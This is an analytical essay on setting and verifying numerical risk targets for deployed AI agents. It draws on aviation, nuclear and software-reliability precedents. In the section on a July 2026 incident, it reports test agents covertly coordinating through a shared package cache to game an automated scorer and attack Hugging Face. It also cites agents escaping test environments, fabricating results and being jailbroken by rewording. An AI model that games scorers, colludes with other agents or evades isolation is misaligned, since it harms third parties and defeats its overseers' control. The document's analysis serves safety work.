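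Suppose that courts use an AI tool to help interpret the law, that one use in a million leads to a serious harm such as a wrongful detention, and that these harms are independent. If courts use the tool 2 million times a year, its provider could truthfully report any of the first three figures:

| Event | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| One particular use causes the harm | 0.0001% |
| At least one harm in a year at a court that uses the tool 2,000 times | 0.2% |
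| At least one harm in a year across all courts | 86% |
| The same, after all courts double their use | 98% |

Measuring risk per use rather than across all uses can affect how the EU AI Act classifies a system. The Act prohibits some uses of AI and treats others as high-risk, including tools that help judges interpret the law. Under Article 6(3), a provider can avoid the high-risk classification if its system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider makes this assessment itself, so it could use the probability of harm per use and call the risk insignificant.

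Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking". A provider could also collect little data and assign zero probability to any harm it has not observed. A provider that checked 100,000 uses of the court tool would have about a 90% chance of finding no harm.

A yearly probability alone would mislead in the opposite direction, making every popular product look dangerous. With enough use, the chance of at least one harm approaches 100% for almost any system, even a very safe one. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. A regulator who sees both the rate per use and the expected number of harms per year can tell whether a product is unsafe or just widely used.

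They argue that the Act puts severity first and brings in probability mainly afterwards. It bans some practices because of what they do to people's rights, however unlikely the worst outcome is. This limits how much a provider can gain by choosing a convenient probability estimate, but it does not help when a system's classification depends on whether its risk is significant.

### What the law requires

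Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the systems' risks. Under Article 9(5), the remaining risk from "each hazard, as well as the overall residual risk" must be acceptable. Covering the overall risk is an advantage over the FAA's certification guidance, which limits the risk from each catastrophic failure condition but not the total. However, the Act does not say what level is acceptable, and Gasiola and colleagues found that the European Commission had not presented a method for calculating risk. The requirement also applies to each system separately, so 50 similar systems could each have an acceptable risk without anyone assessing their combined risk.

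General-purpose models come under different rules. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. This threshold identifies models that need closer attention and does not measure how many copies will run. Measures to manage systemic risk must be proportionate and take its severity and probability into account.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Each signatory must write its own safety framework to meet specified criteria for managing risk, and submit it to the EU AI Office, which oversees these models.

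California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish frameworks, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to keep the yearly probability of a named harm below 1% could at least be challenged on its estimate. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to prevent a significant increase in risk.

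### The argument over the nuclear precedent

Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies compare their technology to nuclear power while ignoring how nuclear engineers dealt with risk. In their account, the risk analyst Chauncey Starr thought technical experts should estimate a technology's risks and democratic institutions should decide how much risk to accept. AI companies now do both, and Khlaaf and Myers West think this leaves decisions about acceptable deaths to people with an interest in selling the product.

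They also say that the companies have changed the meaning of established terms. A safety case is traditionally an argument, with evidence, that a system meets an existing target. They criticise Google DeepMind's framework for using safety cases to set targets. Engineers also certify a system for a particular purpose, whereas AI developers test general abilities and offer the same model for many uses, including military ones.

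They object to the companies' thresholds and favour numerical limits. They cite Safety Integrity Levels, an engineering scale that specifies how often a protective system may fail when needed. At the strictest level, the system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. None of the twelve AI companies had committed to a comparable figure for its safeguards.

The Atomic Energy Commission's own staff chose the early one-in-a-million limit for nuclear power, and industry groups helped shape the later goals. But a public agency adopted those goals after a trial period, and no AI regulator has done anything similar.

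Those who want AI companies to state numerical risk limits agree with much of the criticism. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and Campos and colleagues would have regulators set them through a democratic process. They disagree with the critics about what companies should do until regulators set limits. Campos and colleagues argue that a company already accepts some level of risk whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough, but outsiders cannot see that level. If the company published a number, the public could challenge it, and a regulator could later replace it.

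This is a good argument for disclosure, but it does not make the company's choice legitimate. The number could also seem more precise than it is while estimates of AI risk remain so unreliable.

Adopting Starr's figures would not settle how to limit AI risk across society, because the upper bound he recommended for nuclear power limits individual risk. That bound was about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for each person. If everyone in a country of 300 million faced that risk, about 30,000 people would be expected to die each year.

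## Setting per-instance and aggregate targets for deployed AI

A developer could set two limits on the risk from its AI agents, one for each hour an agent works and one for everything the company deploys in a year. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by writing and running code. Someone must first decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability, as in aviation, and that engineers check each system against it. They found no major legal framework that states such a figure, so the limits in the following example are illustrative.

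### From a catastrophe to an hourly rate

The calculation starts with an event that investigators could recognise if it happened. Here it is a single incident in which AI agents act without authorisation and directly cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The severity figures come from xAI's framework. "Directly" can mean, as it did in EUROCONTROL's limit, that the harm would not have happened without the agents' actions.

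The next step is to set a yearly allowance for all deployment. A government that accepted a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident each year could divide it into ten equal shares of 1 in 1,000. It would give one share to each of nine developers and reserve the tenth for models that nobody is responsible for, such as those that anyone can download and run. Each developer would then divide its share among the ways its agents could cause the incident, much as British officials divided an airplane's allowance among 100 failure conditions. If there were ten ways, each would get 1 in 10,000 a year.

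The remaining input is exposure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. At that level they would work about 263 million (2.6 × 10⁸) agent-hours a year, nearly four times the rough estimate of 69 million hours that the world's airliners fly. If the platform had a developer's whole allowance to itself, the limit would be:

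0.001 per year ÷ 263 million agent-hours per year ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹² per agent-hour

| | 30,000 agents | 300,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-hours per year | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁹ |
| Expected catastrophes per year from one failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| The same with 100 failure conditions | 26 | 263 |
| Hourly rate that keeps the total at 1 in 1,000 a year | 3.8 × 10⁻¹² | 3.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
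| Share of that rate for each of ten conditions | 3.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A developer that copied aviation's one-in-a-billion target would therefore permit a catastrophe about every four years from a single failure condition on a single platform. Meeting the illustrative allowance would require a rate about 260 times lower, or 2,600 times lower after tenfold growth. Even these rates are lenient, because the hours run by customers' agents would also count toward the same allowance.

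However, an agent-hour is not really equivalent to a flight hour, because every flight hour puts passengers at risk, while an agent tidying a spreadsheet is very unlikely to kill anyone. A developer could count only the hours in which an agent has access to something that could cause the named event. If that were one hour in 1,000, exposure would fall to 263,000 hours a year and the permitted rate would rise to about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, close to the aviation figure.

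This refinement is sensible, but the developer would then have to show that the other 99.9% of hours are harmless, which is difficult if an agent can obtain access that nobody meant it to have.

### Who gets which share

If two developers had equal shares of the allowance and one ran 90% of the agent-hours, its permitted hourly rate would be one-ninth of its competitor's. A regulator could instead divide the allowance in proportion to use, which would hold both to the same rate. But when one company grew, the common rate would have to tighten for everybody, even companies that had not grown. Equal shares put that burden on the company that grows, though they also give companies a reason to split in two to get a second share.

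Dividing a total risk target also assumes that the risks of the parts add up to the total risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk continuously, splits a risk budget among three components. If each component stays within its share, the total stays within the budget plus an interaction term for the components' effects on one another. In complex systems, analysts may have to estimate this term instead of assuming that it is small. Agents from different companies increasingly read each other's output and call each other as tools, and these interactions could push the total risk above 1 in 100 even if nine developers each met a limit of 1 in 1,000.

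AI companies have barely begun to set such targets. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks usually have them accept or reject risks one at a time, and often omit or only imply the criteria for accepting the total risk.

### What to count

Developers could express the same yearly allowance per interaction, task, agent-hour, instance or model. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If these all came from the 30,000 agents, each made about 45 decisions an hour, or 12 billion a year in total. The illustrative allowance of 1 in 1,000 then converts as follows:

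| Unit | Rate that uses up the allowance | Harms it suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction (here, one agent decision) | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | A single dangerous answer or action, such as a wrong drug dose | Misses harm that builds up over many steps |
| Task (assumed to take 45 minutes) | 3 × 10⁻¹² | A botched job, such as a faulty update to control software | Tasks change in length |
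| Agent-hour | 4 × 10⁻¹² | Unsupervised activity, such as breaking out of a test environment | A faster agent does more in an hour |
| Instance-year | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | A long-running agent with one post, such as operating a water plant | Many instances run only briefly |
| Model-year (one model in use) | 10⁻³ | Theft of the model, or a flaw in every copy | Takes no account of how much people use the model |

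The length of a task can change quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in the longest sessions of its coding agent, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. If the average task lengthened by that much and the hourly risk stayed the same, the risk per task would rise by about 80%. A company could also make its risk per task look lower by counting each subtask as a task.

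Software targets are often set per request, which works well for frequent, minor failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a failure budget measured in severity-weighted failures per thousand requests. For uses that the EU AI Act would class as high-risk, it allows an undetected failure rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a service with a million requests a year could have 1,000 undetected failures and one with a billion could have a million, but both would have used the same percentage of their budget.

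Agent-hours are the best general unit for agents, because a developer can meter them and a limit per agent-hour covers harm that develops slowly. A chatbot that gives medical advice needs a limit per interaction instead. Neither unit accounts for a flaw that is present in every copy of a model.

### When copies share a failure

All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A prompt that makes one copy misbehave is therefore likely to work on the others, and a bad update can reach all of them on the same day.

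A simple model separates the two kinds of failure:

expected failing agents per year = (*r* × *H*) + (*q* × *f* × *N*)

Here *r* is the rate of independent failures per agent-hour and *H* is the number of agent-hours per year. In the second term, *q* is the yearly chance of a shared failure, *f* is the fraction of running agents it affects, and *N* is the number running at once. Take *r* as 3.8 × 10⁻¹², *q* as 1 in 1,000 and *f* as 58%:

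| | 30,000 agents | 300,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected independent failures per year | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Yearly chance of a shared failure | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Agents that fail together if it happens | 17,400 | 174,000 |
| Expected failing agents per year | 17.4 | 174 |

In the smaller fleet, shared failures account for half of the expected incidents but nearly all of the expected failing agents. Making each agent's own failures rarer would not change *q*. As the fleet grows, the chance of a shared failure stays the same, but the number of agents that fail in one grows in proportion to the fleet.

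Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a more general version of this result. They are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in their own names. They treat a fleet of agents like a portfolio of loans. Each agent's losses have an independent part and a part that comes from a shock to the model all the agents use. A bank can average out independent losses by making many loans, but not losses from a shock that affects every borrower.

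The measure used here is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Suppose each agent causes $1,000 of independent losses in an average year, and a shared flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year would cost another $100,000 per agent. The expected annual loss is then $1,100 per agent. In a very large fleet without the flaw, the average loss over the worst 1% of years approaches $1,000 per agent, because independent losses average out. With the flaw, it approaches $11,000 per agent, and adding agents cannot lower it below that. The total for the fleet is about $330 million with 30,000 agents and $3.3 billion with 300,000.

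Nagaraj and Lee stress that all their parameters are illustrative and that nobody has calibrated the model to real deployments. Their theorem shows that a shared shock does not average out, but it cannot be used to estimate the shock's probability.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate attacked another company together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of the research organisation METR and one of Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened. On 8 July, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a test in which agents break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents based on several models.

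The agents all installed software through the same internal package repository, which did not isolate them from one another. One agent set up a message board there by creating directories in the repository's cache. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had found the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Because of a mistake in the test, many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a general way to trick the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thinks they mainly did so to learn how the scorer worked.

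If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of joining such an attack, about 12 would have joined. In fact 700 did, or 58%, which is the value of *f* in the table above. The right figure depends on which agents are counted. The 700 were only a few percent of all the agents that OpenAI launched, since most never took part in the board.

The incident also doesn't fit the simple model exactly. A bad update would make copies fail separately but at the same time, whereas these agents recruited and organised one another. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all task assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others.

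Nagaraj and Lee's contagion model is closer to this pattern. An outbreak dies out after a few agents if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, but it can spread through much of the fleet if the average is above one. At an average of 1.5, it would reach 58% of a large fleet. The attack on the message board reached the same share, but this does not show that it spread in the way the model assumes. In the model, dividing the fleet into ten isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 6% of all agents.

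That remedy works only if the groups are isolated. OpenAI had intended complete isolation, but a shared tool broke it. METR's account has gaps, because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable to read the transcripts, and their data missed some of the activity. The general finding that hundreds of agents acted together does not depend on exact counts.

### A separate target for each model

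An hourly limit works badly for an incident like this. If investigators count each of the 700 failing agents, one attack looks like 700 separate accidents and exceeds any hourly target. If they count one incident and divide it by all the agent-hours, it looks like a rare fault in an otherwise reliable fleet. An engineer who tests agents one at a time may never see this kind of failure.

A developer should therefore have a second limit, on the yearly chance that any single cause makes many copies fail together and so causes the named catastrophe. In the example, the developer could reserve half of its 1 in 1,000 a year for shared failures, which would give each of the five models in use 1 in 10,000 a year. The other half would cover independent failures, so the hourly limit would fall to 1.9 × 10⁻¹².

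A regulator might want the shared limit to be stricter still, because a shared failure could do much more harm. The Dutch limit on nuclear accidents, which tightens with the square of the number of deaths, is a precedent.

The limit should also cover tools that several models depend on. OpenAI's agents came from different models but used one package repository, and a target that applied only to individual models might not have covered the danger. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents can share a risk even without a common model or tool. If agents defer to each other more when conditions are bad, they will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Nobody can assign that risk to one model, so it belongs in the interaction term.

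Estimating *q* is even harder than estimating an hourly rate, but part of the target could be a design rule that needs no estimate. The FAA bans single failures that would be catastrophic. A regulator could similarly require that no single update, stolen password or malicious prompt can reach more than a small fraction of agents with dangerous access. Releasing updates in stages would help limit the reach of a single update, and using a different model to check important actions would help against malicious prompts.

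### Rules for growth

The number of agents can grow much faster than the number of aircraft or reactors. If agent-hours doubled every three months, the permitted risk per agent-hour would have to fall sixteenfold in a year to keep the total risk constant. Airlines have taken about a decade to halve their risk. A target for AI therefore needs a rule that takes effect before agent-hours grow.

The simplest is a cap on exposure:

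maximum agent-hours per year = yearly allowance ÷ demonstrated hourly rate

A developer with a demonstrated rate of 10⁻¹¹ and the illustrative allowance of 1 in 1,000 could run 100 million agent-hours a year, or about 11,400 agents around the clock. To run 30,000, it would first have to show a lower rate. Companies already know how many agents they run, so a regulator could check compliance fairly easily. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could verify the count. However, a cap also limits useful work, and customers may move to a company with more room left under its own cap.

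A second approach lets the company grow but tightens the rate in steps:

| Agent-hours per year | Agents running around the clock | Highest permitted hourly rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10⁸ | About 11,000 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Up to 10⁹ | About 114,000 | 10⁻¹² |
| Up to 10¹⁰ | About 1.1 million | 10⁻¹³ |

At the top of each band, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.001 a year. A developer would have to meet the stricter rate before moving up a band. Steps of a factor of ten also suit the quality of the evidence. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating likelihood to within an order of magnitude, rather than seeking precise probabilities, where there is little or no history to learn from.

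Both rules depend on an estimate the company made in advance. The company also needs a trigger for faults that appear in service, like the FAA's fleet risk calculation. Suppose a developer finds that its agents use a password without permission once in 10,000 agent-hours, and judges that one such case in a million would lead to a catastrophe. The rate of catastrophes is then 10⁻¹⁰ per agent-hour. If 30,000 agents ran for another six months, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.013, which is 13 times the developer's allowance for a whole year.

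If the trigger were a tenth of the yearly allowance, the agents would reach it in about 33 hours, so the developer would have that long to correct the fault or withdraw the agents' access. With 300,000 agents, the developer would have a little over three hours. A review board that meets weekly could not enforce such a limit, so the developer would need to decide beforehand who can stop the agents and how.

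Some of the data needed to set these targets exists. Anthropic says its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff receive about 50 of them. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, OpenAI has said it will regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and began with six. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies and outside bodies track incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or oversight.

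The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from large AI companies going against what their users wanted, escaping from test environments or fabricating results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. A trigger would also need the number of agent-hours over which the incidents occurred, because 44 in a million hours would be far more worrying than 44 in a billion. It would need consistent reporting too, since a company that looks harder for misbehaviour will find more of it.

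A cap is the most practical of these rules to start with, because it limits the harm from a wrong estimate. If the true rate is ten times the demonstrated one, a capped fleet's risk is ten times its allowance, while the risk of a fleet that has also grown tenfold is a hundred times that allowance.

### Attackers and short-lived models

An aviation engineer can usually treat failures as random, but some AI failures are caused deliberately. A failure rate per interaction means little when the user chooses the interactions and can try again. Levy and Perl's method deliberately excludes malicious attacks, but they cite research in which leading models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time after small changes in format. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 would have a 92% chance of succeeding at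 least once.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that a fleet running one model becomes a more attractive target as it grows, if the attacker's reward rises with the number of agents and the cost of developing the attack does not. The chance of a shared failure, *q*, would then increase with *N*. If *q* rose in proportion to *N*, a fleet ten times larger would have ten times as many attacks, each affecting ten times as many agents, so the expected number of failing agents would rise a hundredfold.

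For deliberate misuse, a developer could instead limit the chance that a determined group defeats the safeguards within a stated amount of time and effort. In setting that limit, the developer would have to assume that a successful method spreads, because anyone who finds one can publish it.

Another problem is that developers often replace AI models within months, whereas an airliner type can fly for decades while engineers find and remove its faults. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and new releases keep changing how a model makes decisions, so an average time between failures does not describe it well. They add that engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates and combine those rates, as they would for a power grid.

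Frequent replacement also creates a loophole, because if each new model came with its own lifetime allowance of 1 in 10,000, a company that released four a year would be allowed 4 in 10,000 a year. The allowance should therefore be set per developer per year. A model in use for three months would get a quarter of that allowance, or less if new models turned out to be most dangerous in their first weeks.

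### Harm that has no limit or cannot be undone

An airliner crash mostly kills people aboard, which roughly limits the harm. The illustrative event has a minimum death toll but no maximum, so an incident that kills 101 people and one that kills a billion would both count once against the allowance.

Multiplying probability by severity does not solve this. A 1 in 10 billion yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 0.8 expected deaths a year, which would look minor beside the deaths caused by many ordinary products. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot of expected risk, because an extreme but very unlikely harm can end up in the lowest category. Making the limit stricter as severity rises works better, up to a point. The Dutch formula would limit the yearly probability of an accident that killed a million people to 10⁻¹⁵, and of one that killed everyone to about 10⁻²³.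 No evidence could support figures like these, so for the worst outcomes a regulator would have to forbid certain capabilities or kinds of access instead.

The illustrative limit of 1 in 100 a year for all deployment amounts to a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over a century. A society might accept that for incidents from which it can recover and learn. But human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would be irreversible, so what matters is the chance that it ever happens, and any constant yearly risk eventually makes it almost certain.

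The total risk stays limited only if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the yearly risk began at 1 in 2,000 and halved every decade, the total would never exceed 1% (10 × 0.0005 × 2 = 0.01). If progress stopped after 30 years, the yearly risk would stay at about 1 in 16,000, and the total would reach 1% after another 20 years.

In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) define a catastrophe as a state that a system cannot leave, and calculate the chance of reaching it by a chosen time. This measure suits irreversible harm, but their two examples, a warehouse robot and a banking agent, cover 0.75 seconds, and they say their risk scores are useful only for comparison.

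Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection cannot reduce the risk of an irreversible harm and that only prevention can, for example by removing an agent's ability to take the action. They reach this conclusion largely because they assume detection comes too late to stop the harm. Anthropic says its monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, so a successful block would count as prevention under Nagaraj and Lee's definition. But a monitor that misses one harmful action in a million still leaves some risk each year, while an agent without access to a weapons laboratory's controls would have to find a way in before it could misuse them.

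An in-service trigger, which requires corrective action once problems appear in operation, is also much weaker for AI than for aircraft. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX after a second crash until the design was corrected. To prevent an irreversible catastrophe, an AI developer would have to act on near misses, and any risk it had already run would count permanently against the aggregate target.

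## Whether targets for very rare failures can be shown to be met

A limit of one failure in a billion hours is of little use unless someone can tell whether a system meets it. The direct way to find out is to run the system and count its failures, but this takes longer for stricter limits.

### The 3/n rule

If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, its chance of getting through all of them without a failure is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a statistician can therefore say with 95% confidence:

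failure rate < 3 ÷ n

If 300 trials produce no failures, they support an upper limit of 1% on the probability of failure per trial. Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation for one airplane. The example fleet of 5,000 airplanes would take 200 years to fly that many hours, and all the world's airliners together would take about 43. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to 4.7 billion hours.

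A system that meets the target can also fail the test. An airplane that fails at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would average three failures in 3 billion hours and have only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 74% chance, its failure rate would need to be one-tenth of the limit.

Running more units makes it quicker to show that a fixed hourly limit is met, but not a fleet-wide one. If a developer is allowed one catastrophe in 1,000 years across all its AI agents, the rule of three requires 3,000 years without a catastrophe, however many agents it runs. Doubling the fleet doubles the hours of evidence each year, but it also halves the permitted rate per hour.

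### The case against testing software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software required to have at most a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. With ten copies tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years. They thought the cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

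Extrapolating from bugs already fixed can still require impractically long testing. A reliability growth model fits a trend to the failure rate as programmers fix bugs and predicts the rate after the latest correction. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% with one bug removed to 0.08% with six removed. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of these would require running the program for 340,000 years. For five other programs, the estimated time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues at failure rates far below any that the experimenters measured.

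Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the computer follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, this is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the failure rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour.

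Testing can show that versions of a program do not fail independently, but it cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would have. With more reliable software, an experimenter would probably see no joint failures. If three versions each failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and at least two failed together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a century of testing would have about an 8% chance of revealing a joint failure. Assuming independence would then give a joint failure rate several hundred times too low.

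Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they run in use. If a system handles only one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, a test to the same requirement takes 1.3 years. This does not help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs per second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion after considering a wider range of evidence, including experience with similar products and good engineering practice. They found that combining several kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not by nearly enough to show that targets for very rare failures are met.

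They also put the limits of testing in terms of what happens next. If an engineer has little prior knowledge of a program and it has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is roughly

t ÷ (t + s)

A system that has run for a million hours without failure has about an even chance of doing so for another million. Strong prior knowledge about the system can improve that chance, but the engineer has to justify that knowledge with evidence from outside the test.

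### What aviation does instead

Aircraft engineers calculate the rates of very rare failures by measuring how often individual parts fail and multiplying the results. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, confirming either rate takes only 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 airplanes could fly in about a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both sensors fail within the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰, a rate nobody could measure directly.

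A common cause would make this figure too low. If only one sensor failure in 10,000 had a cause that also disabled the other sensor, the joint rate would be about 10⁻⁹, more than ten times the calculated figure. Engineers would need records of tens of thousands of sensor failures to detect a shared cause this rare. They therefore look for shared causes by inspection, checking whether a burst tyre or a fire could damage both sensors, whether both depend on one power supply, and whether a mechanic could make the same mistake on both.

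Two computers that run the same program share its bugs, so multiplying their failure probabilities does not work for software. Manufacturers instead follow development standards that get stricter as the possible effect of a failure gets worse. The usual standard for airliners is DO-178C. At its strictest level, developers must trace the code to written requirements, have people other than the author check much of the work, and show that their tests exercise every condition that can affect a decision in the code.

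A developer that does all this has shown that it followed the process but has not estimated a failure rate. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

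This is a reasonable compromise, and the accident record of airliners supports it. But the record can't confirm that any single failure condition meets the target. If a failure had never happened in five years of the world's flying, or about 345 million hours, the 3/n rule would only show that its rate was below 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Checking code against its requirements also doesn't catch errors in the requirements themselves. The error in the 737 MAX's MCAS was mainly in what Boeing had designed the software to do.

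AI developers could not simply adopt DO-178C for their models. Nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line, so reviewers have no code for each behaviour to trace to a requirement.

### Calculated and observed reactor accidents

Reactors have had enough serious accidents to allow a rough comparison between calculation and experience. The *Reactor Safety Study* calculated about 5 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year. The observed rate depends on which accidents one includes, as well as on whether one counts accidents or damaged cores. Over the roughly 14,500 reactor-years up to 2011, the possible counts are:

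| What is in the count | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima as one accident each | 2 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The same with Chernobyl | 3 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Every core damaged in those three accidents | 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The three accidents and four earlier or smaller ones | 7 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Every core damaged in those seven accidents | 9 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

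In the four additional accidents, some fuel melted at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, at Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

Each count can be defended. Chernobyl's reactor was unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment building, so its accident is weak evidence about American reactors. An estimate that leaves it out should also leave out the years that similar reactors ran, which raises the rate slightly. Lucens could be left out because it was a small experimental plant, and Saint-Laurent because only a little fuel melted there. But excluding every accident at an unusual reactor makes the rate look low, and the next generation of reactors will also include unfamiliar designs. Counting melted cores makes sense for estimating the total damage, but counting accidents is better for testing a calculated rate, because the three meltdowns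 at Fukushima had one cause.

The rate also depends on when the count ends. Ending it in 2011, just after an accident, exaggerates the rate. The world's reactors have since run for about 6,500 more reactor-years without a meltdown, which lowers the rate for three accidents to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

If the true average were 5 × 10⁻⁵, about one accident would be expected in 21,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be 9%. At 10⁻⁴, the chance would be 35%. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the calculated figure was too low for the world as a whole. It is strong evidence against an average of 10⁻⁵ for past reactors, because the chance of three or more accidents would then have been about 1 in 760.

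The record can't show that today's reactors are much better either. American reactors have run for roughly 4,600 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, which shows only that their meltdown rate is below about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, 6.5 times the NRC's benchmark. Confirming that new reactors meet the common international benchmark of 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or 750 years for a fleet of 400.

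Nuclear engineers therefore rely on calculations, whose quality varies. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000), by a safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the core damage estimates that American plant owners had submitted to the NRC. The Callaway and Wolf Creek plants have the same standardised design, but by the owners' estimates, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. Watts Bar was initially estimated to be 13 times more likely to have an accident than its sister plant Sequoyah, but only twice as likely after some recalculation.

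Lochbaum also concluded that the results were too optimistic. He found that the analysts assumed plants always complied with safety requirements, although owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. They also assumed that the designs had no errors and that the steel vessel around the core could not fail. Leaving out these problems mostly lowers the risk estimate, which supports his conclusion. The differences between twin plants do not support it on their own, since an analyst can also be too pessimistic. NRC rules at the time set no minimum standard for these calculations.

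### Forecasting rare AI behaviour

AI developers can collect experience faster than Butler and Finelli thought possible for flight software, because they can run thousands of copies at once. A fleet of 30,000 agents would log 3 billion hours in about 11 years. But developers replace their models within months, and the limits derived earlier for AI agents are far below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test.

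Language models answer partly at random, so a prompt that a model usually refuses may produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability for each prompt in a small sample, fits a trend to the ten highest probabilities, and uses it to forecast the highest probability in a much larger sample.

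The trend comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the negative natural logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks by roughly the same proportion. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in 22,000 tries and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 3,000, this value falls by a fifth, from 10 to 8. On the same trend, the worst in 100,000 would succeed once in about 170 tries and the worst in a billion once in eight.

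Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 others. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the typical error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

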